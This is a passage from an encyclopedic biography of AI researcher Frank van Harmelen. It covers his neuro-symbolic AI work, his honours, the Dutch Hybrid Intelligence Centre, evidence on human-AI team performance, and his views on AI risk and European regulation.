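From about 2017 van Harmelen's group turned to neuro-symbolic AI, which combines machine learning with explicit, logical representations of knowledge. The group uses knowledge graphs to supply learning programs with facts they would otherwise have to pick up from many examples. It also uses learning programs to fill gaps in the graphs, for example by proposing that a drug treats a disease because drugs with similar connections treat it.

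Researchers had combined the two in so many ways that it was hard to compare their systems. In 2019 van Harmelen and his colleague Annette ten Teije proposed a notation they called a boxology. Boxes stand for what goes into and comes out of a component, and ovals for the component itself, which either learns or reasons. A program that adds two handwritten digits could look like this, with square brackets for boxes and round ones for ovals:

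```
[image of two digits] → (learn) → [symbols 3 and 5] → (reason) → [symbol 8]
```

A neural network reads the digits and ordinary arithmetic adds them. The network has to learn only ten shapes, and the addition works for pairs of digits the network never saw in training. If the answer is wrong, the middle box shows whether the reading or the adding failed. A program that recognises features in a medical scan and then applies a guideline to them follows the same pattern.

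Van Harmelen had sorted a confusing field by where in each system the work is done, as he did with the fourteen two-level systems in his thesis. The notation does not predict which design will perform best. VU Amsterdam lists several groups that have adopted it, including one in Vienna that used it to review 300 systems and one in Hannover that built an editor to check the diagrams for errors. He and ten Teije appear to be co-authors of the Vienna review, so the Hannover editor is better evidence of independent interest.

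Some neuro-symbolic systems put the logic inside the training process instead. A neural network learns through many small adjustments, each of which should slightly reduce its error. To learn from a rule, it needs a measure of how nearly the rule holds. Fuzzy logic provides one by letting truth vary between 0 and 1, but it has many competing definitions of words such as "and". If *a* and *b* are the truth values of two statements, three common definitions of "*a* and *b*" are:

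- the minimum, min(*a*, *b*);
- the product, *ab*;
- the Łukasiewicz version, max(0, *a* + *b* − 1).

Suppose a network gives the statements the values 0.3 and 0.4, and both should be true. The minimum is 0.3, and raising the second value doesn't change it, so the network learns only about the first statement. The Łukasiewicz version gives 0, and small changes to either value don't change that, so the network learns nothing. The product is 0.12 and rises when either value rises.

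Emile van Krieken, Erman Acar and van Harmelen analysed a large collection of such operators in 2022 and found many of them, including some of the best known, highly unsuitable for learning. Rules of the form "if *a* then *b*" have a further problem. One common definition of their truth value is 1 − *a* + *ab*. Suppose the rule is "if it is a raven, it is black", and a network assigns 0.2 to "raven" and 0.1 to "black". Lowering "raven" by 0.01 increases the rule's truth value by 0.009, while raising "black" by the same amount increases it by only 0.002. Training therefore mostly lowers the network's value for "raven". In their experiments, the combinations of operators that helped most no longer obeyed the usual laws of logic, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to give a network the guarantees of logic by training it on rules.

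Van Harmelen has since argued for keeping the parts separate. According to VU Amsterdam's *News*, his keynote on "loosely coupled" architectures was on 5 March 2026, at the ICAART conference in Marbella. In the abstract, he says that learning systems need too much data, are opaque, generalise poorly and are not designed to keep learning in use, while knowledge-based systems are hard to scale and handle noise badly. He proposes building systems from separate components arranged in reusable design patterns. Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026) reach a similar position from software engineering in *Beyond Monolithic Models*, objecting that today's large models entangle perception, reasoning and decision-making. In a loosely coupled system, however, if the network misreads a digit, the arithmetic component will add the wrong number, and the network will not learn from the mistake unless the designers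 build a feedback path.

The most serious objection is that the symbolic part may be unnecessary. Van Harmelen raises it himself in the slides of a talk, *Symbolic & Sub-Symbolic AI*. The argument is that language models have purely neural representations, so researchers can "happily stay in the neural paradigm". He replies that language models are not models of the world, and that reasoning about the world is different from reproducing linguistic patterns. He thinks AI systems will need world models that are partly neural and partly symbolic.

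This reply has become harder to defend because language models now solve research-level problems in mathematics without being given an ontology or a set of inference rules. If a network can form a usable model of the world from its training data, engineers have less reason to write one by hand. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, see persistent problems with reliable symbolic reasoning in large models, and consider combining neural and symbolic methods most promising where users need structured knowledge, explanations and trustworthiness.

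The argument for symbols is stronger when it is based on checking and control. When a language model writes a proof and a proof checker verifies each step, the two form a loosely coupled system much like the one van Harmelen worked on in Edinburgh, where CLAM proposed a plan and Oyster checked it. And if Swiss Life changes what counts as an IT project, it can edit one definition and see what follows. But this argument gives symbols a narrower role than he has in mind, because the neural network does the reasoning and the checker verifies it.

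### Honours

The CV published by Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam states that van Harmelen joined the "Royal Netherlands Society of Sciences and Humanities" in 2015. This is almost certainly the KHMW, a learned society whose English name is the Royal Holland Society of Sciences and Humanities (VU Amsterdam, *VU scientists appointed as members of KHMW*, 2025), rather than the similarly named national academy, the KNAW. Utrecht University's *Anna Akhmanova, Bas van Bavel and Hajo Reijers appointed as KHMW members* traces the KHMW back to 1752. Amsterdam Data Science's *Frank van Harmelen & Maarten de Rijke Appointed KNAW Members* lists him among 26 new KNAW members, and University of Groningen (2017) dates their election to May 2017. The biography from ICAART lists the two memberships separately.

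The European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI) gave him its Distinguished Service Award in 2025, largely for organising conferences and research. According to EurAI's *Distinguished Service Award 2025*, he is the first Dutch recipient. Alan Bundy received the award in 2020.

| Year | Honour |
|---|---|
| 2007 | Fellow of EurAI |
| 2014 | Member of Academia Europaea |
| 2015 | Member of the Royal Holland Society of Sciences and Humanities (KHMW) |
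| 2017 | Member of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW) |
| 2024 | Foreign member of the Royal Flemish Academy of Belgium for Science and the Arts |
| 2025 | EurAI Distinguished Service Award |

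## Hybrid intelligence: the idea, the research centre and his public views

In 2019 van Harmelen and colleagues from several Dutch universities won a ten-year grant to study AI systems that work in teams with people. *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (Akata, Balliet and colleagues, 2020), which van Harmelen wrote with 25 co-authors, sets out the programme. It defines hybrid intelligence as the combination of human and machine intelligence, meant to extend human intellect instead of replacing it and to achieve goals that neither people nor machines could reach alone. The last condition is demanding, because a program that makes a doctor more accurate does not meet it if the program would do just as well without the doctor.

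### Partners and tools

Dalibor Vasilic, a plastic surgeon at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, operates with a robotic microscope. It is a tool that obeys spoken commands such as "now turn 10 degrees to the right", as van Harmelen explains in Ammodo's September 2023 interview, *Frank van Harmelen on how humans and machines can work together successfully*. With full automation, a robot would perform the operation by itself. Under human supervision, the robot would still do the work, and Vasilic would approve or correct it. A hybrid version of the microscope would follow the operation, anticipate what the surgeon needs and zoom in at the right moment.

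In *Hybrid Intelligence*, a set of slides from about 2025, Van Harmelen quotes Vasilic before and after Vasilic had worked with the machine. In 2020, when the hospital bought it, Vasilic called the possibilities endless. In 2022 he said, "It doesn't adapt to me, I have to adapt to it."

Akata and colleagues want reciprocity between people and machines. They see this as what distinguishes hybrid intelligence from "human-in-the-loop" machine learning, in which people typically label data or correct a program's output. A hybrid system also has to keep track of what its human partners know, want and are good at.

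They divide the task into four aims: making hybrid systems collaborative, adaptive, responsible and explainable. In one of their scenarios, a robot dog accompanies a teenager with leukaemia during long periods in hospital. The dog collaborates by answering simple questions about diet or the day's schedule and passing medical ones to the right member of staff. It adapts by remembering what it has already explained. It also explains medical terms, monitors the patient's mood and advises the specialists on it. The specialists will want reasons when it reports that the patient is unhappy.

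In VU Amsterdam's *Frank van Harmelen in the Knowledge Graph Insights podcast* (2025), van Harmelen says that responsibility has perhaps been the hardest of the four aims, because a team's shared norms have "proved quite elusive" when researchers try to make them computationally concrete. Suppose the teenager tells the dog something in confidence that the doctors would want to know. A programmer could write the rule "report anything that matters for the treatment", but someone would still have to define what matters, which may depend on the patient's age, what the staff have promised, and how serious the secret is.

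The 2020 agenda helps to explain why. People often leave their norms unstated, those involved in a decision may have conflicting values, and designers still lack good ways to turn an abstract value such as privacy into a concrete requirement. Law is easier because legislators have already written the rules down. Knowledge-based systems have long applied tax and benefit rules, though a person still has to interpret the facts of each case. Some researchers instead let users state their norms while the system is running. The designers then don't have to choose a moral theory in advance, but they still need a way to settle disagreements between the patient and the doctor. Adaptivity adds another problem, because a system that keeps learning may learn behaviour its designers would never have allowed.

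### The Hybrid Intelligence Centre

The Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science granted the Hybrid Intelligence Centre €20 million over ten years, according to Amsterdam Data Science's launch notice, *Hybrid Intelligence Centre Launched*. Catholijn Jonker, a professor of AI in Delft and then the Centre's vice-coordinator, puts the subsidy at €19 million and the total at €41.9 million in a CV published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2021). The project runs from 2020 to 2029, according to Leiden University's *The Hybrid Intelligence Centre*.

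The launch notice lists six universities: the two in Amsterdam and those in Delft, Groningen, Leiden and Utrecht. Later accounts, including the Ammodo interview and van Harmelen's university profile, give the number as seven.

Van Harmelen's slides list 30 doctoral students and postdocs in the Centre's first cohort (2020 to 2023), 20 in the second (2023 to 2026), and 25 more whom the Centre was about to hire for 2025 to 2028. The total is 50 without the third cohort and 75 with it. In September 2023 he spoke of about eighty doctoral students, which is hard to reconcile with the slides unless he was including students paid from other funds. Utrecht University's *PhD Position in Justifications in Human-AI Teams for Hybrid Intelligence* advertises one of the Centre's doctoral posts.

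Van Harmelen directed the Centre from its start in 2020. In July 2025 Jonker joined the Vrije Universiteit for one day a week to lead the Centre, according to his group's news page. Her biography for a conference that September lists her as the Centre's coordinator. In November 2026 van Harmelen's university profile still listed him as the grant's principal investigator, the scientist formally responsible for it.

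### Experiments with teammates

Good teammates think about what the others know, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. It comes in levels. Suppose you are negotiating with a program over who gets which working days. A program without theory of mind considers only the offers. With first-order theory of mind, it infers from your offers that you care most about having Fridays off. With second-order theory of mind, it also considers what you will infer about its preferences, so it may avoid opening with its most important demand. Programs with theory of mind reason about someone else's reasoning, rather than their own as in Van Harmelen's thesis.

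In 2013 de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij simulated software agents with different levels of theory of mind. Akata and colleagues report that second-order theory of mind helped in competitive, cooperative and mixed games. According to Van Harmelen's slides, agents with deeper levels also gave people better support in negotiations. The study came seven years before the Centre, but Groningen researchers have continued the work with video games in which they can set how much information the computer has about its opponent or teammate. According to VU Amsterdam's *How can we collaborate better with artificial intelligence?*, the computer plays better when it has more information about its opponent. But a better player is not necessarily a better partner, and each further level of reasoning takes more computation, so the thesis's question about when deliberation is worthwhile applies here too.

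A 2022 study by Verma and Acar dealt more directly with learning to cooperate. They trained one group of agents for a game called Space Canons on the game score, a second on rewards that people gave for cooperative behaviour, and a third by having the agents infer a goal from examples of people cooperating. The agents rewarded by people did best, and those trained on the score did worst. If this holds outside the game, designers cannot expect to make a program a good teammate just by rewarding it for the team's results.

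The Centre also works with children. Ligthart and colleagues studied whether personalised conversation would keep children engaged with a robot once the novelty had worn off. Forty-six children aged eight to ten each had five 15-minute conversations with the robot over two months. The researchers measured the children's willingness to continue, how much they revealed about themselves, and how positive their emotions were. These are sensible measures of a relationship, but they can't show whether a child and a robot achieve something together that neither could achieve alone.

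### The sandwich

Van Harmelen uses "sandwich" for a design that puts language models at both ends of a conversation and other kinds of reasoning in between. The design would suit the Centre's work on lifestyle advice for people with diabetes. A patient might write that she is going running before dinner and ask whether she should eat first. The first language model would turn her message into a list of facts, including the planned exercise, the time and her medication. A reasoning program would compare these facts with a medical guideline and her doctor's instructions. The second language model would put the result into plain words.

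This is a loosely coupled system of the kind he defended in his 2026 keynote, and it has the same strengths and weaknesses. The doctor can read and change the rules in the middle, but the program will reason from the wrong facts if the first model overlooks the insulin the patient has just taken. The second model may also phrase a correct answer misleadingly.

### Will AI replace people?

Van Harmelen's slogan describes AI systems that collaborate with people instead of replacing them. It can be read as a forecast about work, a factual claim that human and machine strengths complement each other, or a value, and each reading needs different evidence.

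He often introduces the subject with failed forecasts. In his slides he quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who advised people to stop training as radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. He also quotes Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, who thought a highly specialised radiologist might be in greater danger of being replaced than his own assistant, and Elon Musk, who in 2015 expected fully autonomous cars in about three years. In 2023, Van Harmelen himself thought that computers would not replace radiologists soon, but that radiologists would have to work with AI systems that suggest improvements to their diagnoses.

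Musk's deadline passed without such cars, and hospitals still employed radiologists after Hinton's deadline, but missed deadlines mainly show that the timing was wrong. Tests of AI on paid work are better evidence. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on an online platform, in fields such as architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. AI agents got the same brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects, though Mazeika and colleagues saw models improving steadily.

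That result fitted the slogan when it appeared, but it is more than a year old and isn't evidence of a lasting limit on what agents can do. An agent that completes a project from the brief alone is doing the freelancer's job, so the forecast becomes weaker as the success rate rises. In the Ammodo interview, van Harmelen recommended exploring how people and machines can complement each other instead of worrying about AI taking over jobs, but freelancers may have reason to do both.

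He can reply that the index, whatever its scores, leaves out the work he cares about most. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work and projects that require interaction with people, and every brief contained the information needed to finish the job. Surgeons and teachers rarely get such a brief. If he relies on that, his forecast covers only jobs in which working with other people is a large part of the task, and the index provides no evidence either way about those jobs.

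Van Harmelen told Ammodo that he had stopped making forecasts after failing to foresee ChatGPT. In the undated VU Amsterdam interview, from about 2025, he said that AI could not yet formulate new hypotheses or design new experiments, though perhaps it would one day. AI systems now produce new research results, at least in mathematics.

### Do people and machines complement each other?

The second claim does not depend on what employers do. If people and machines have different strengths, a team of both should outperform either working alone. Jonker (2025), in *Hybrid Human-AI Intelligence to Strengthen the Reflective and Learning Capacity of Organisations*, says that such teams do so in knowledge-intensive work in changing contexts.

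In experiments, however, teams of humans and AI have on average done worse than whichever of the two was better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The gap was −0.23 in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. Teams still did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64).

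The average conceals a large difference. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI produced a team that beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three tasks that one research team tested in the same way. The percentages of correct answers on two of them were:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
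|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81 | 73 | 90 |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |

In nearly all the experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging which of the AI's suggestions to overrule. If so, complementarity will become rarer as AI improves, because the AI will more often be better at the task than the person.

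The successor study covers generative AI, which was rare in the first. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read the literature, and their October 2026 run included 420 papers. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two partners working alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the automated reading may contain errors. However, the pattern matches that in the earlier, largely separate set of studies.

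Van Harmelen has two good replies. The first is that most of these experiments tested a person reviewing a machine's answer, which is close to the supervision that hybrid intelligence is supposed to improve on. Only three experiments in the 2024 study assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. In the 2026 study, results were better when people and AI divided the work, though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other features of those experiments might explain the difference. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference in the 2024 study, but in the 2026 study they were associated with larger gains over people working alone, which is some encouragement for the aim of explainability.

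The second reply is that hybrid intelligence is by definition meant to reach goals that neither partner can reach alone, whereas the 2024 analysis required a score for each partner working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that their analysis therefore leaves out tasks that only a team can do. The objection is fair, but it means the Centre has to produce such tasks and measure the results, which its experiments with children and games have not done.

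He has also argued that people and machines complement each other because they learn differently. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) brings together work from AI and cognitive science on how people and machines apply old knowledge to new cases. Van Harmelen led the project with his colleague Filip Ilievski, and the article appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in September 2025. People can form a concept from a few examples, combine familiar parts in new ways, and cope with situations unlike those they have seen. Statistical learning systems can find complex patterns in huge data sets, but they become unreliable on cases far from their training data. Knowledge-based systems can also combine familiar parts, and their rules are open to inspection, but these systems work only on subjects that someone can formalise.

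The article explains why a team might do better but doesn't test whether one does. It acknowledges that in many domains human-AI teams still do worse than the best person or the best AI model alone. Differences in how partners learn are useful only if the weaker partner is sometimes right when the stronger one is wrong, and the team can tell when that happens. Ilievski and colleagues think a human expert can easily catch a language model's invented facts, but the fake hotel reviews suggest that people do this less reliably when the machine knows more than they do.

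The list of human strengths has also become shorter. In 2020 Akata and colleagues described AI systems as "idiots savants" that matched experts only in a very narrow range and lacked general knowledge and common sense. Language models are no longer limited to such a narrow range. Human partners may still be able to make up for the models' remaining weaknesses, but researchers will have to keep checking what those weaknesses are.

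### Collaboration as a value

Van Harmelen also uses the slogan to express a value. In the 2025 podcast he said that everyone who works on AI should remember that its purpose is to collaborate with people, not replace them.

In this sense, neither the freelance projects nor the experiments refute it, because they cannot establish what people ought to want. The 2020 agenda supports it on the grounds that people need help with problems such as climate change and pandemics but do not want machines to rule them. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise accept that outperforming an unaided person can be the right goal where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation.

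Keeping a person in charge can reduce accuracy, however. In the hotel-review experiment, accuracy fell from 73 to 69 per cent. That loss may be acceptable in a decision about someone's benefits, where the applicant should be able to hold an official to account. It is harder to justify for a medical scan if the machine alone would miss fewer tumours. Van Harmelen's general principle does not settle such cases or specify how much accuracy people should give up to stay involved.

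### Risk, regulation and Europe

The Dutch broadcaster NOS quoted van Harmelen in May 2023, after Hinton left Google and commented on the future of AI. In interviews over the following months, van Harmelen spoke mainly about the dangers of systems already in use. He told Ammodo that chatbots give plausible but false answers, which is especially risky in medicine, and that they can reproduce prejudices in their training data. He also said that nobody understands why they know some things and not others. In VU Amsterdam's *Frank van Harmelen in Nieuwsuur* (2023), he says that American companies keep their training data secret. He calls for regulation and compares chatbots to a new medicine that doctors prescribe to a couple hundred million patients without knowing exactly whom it can cure or why it works.

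The comparison is a good argument for testing before release, but regulators can test a medicine against its stated purpose, whereas users keep finding new purposes for a chatbot, so regulators would also have to monitor it after release. In the Ammodo interview he also mentions experiments with AI that acts on its own initiative, which he says raise the question of whether AI needs rules like those in biology on human cloning and genetically modified food.

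He rejects the idea that machines will overtake people on a single scale of intelligence. "Machine intelligence will not exceed human intelligence, it will be different," he told the newspaper de Volkskrant, according to Stichting VU's *F. van Harmelen and F. Hermans on dangers and possibilities of AI* (2024). He expects machines and people each to surpass the other in some respects. This is a reasonable objection to crude comparisons, but a system that far exceeds people in a few abilities can still do great harm, even if it remains worse at many others.

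Van Harmelen said in the podcast that big technology companies dominate the American debate about AI and a centralist government dominates the Chinese one, while the European debate centres on responsibility, which he considers a strength of European AI. In the undated interview he said that America had disbanded ethics teams under Trump and that outsiders could not see clearly what China was doing, which gave Europe a great opportunity to take the lead. On this account, Europe's advantage lies in its researchers' aims. To turn it into a technical lead, they would have to solve the problem he calls the hardest of the four and give machines norms they can apply.
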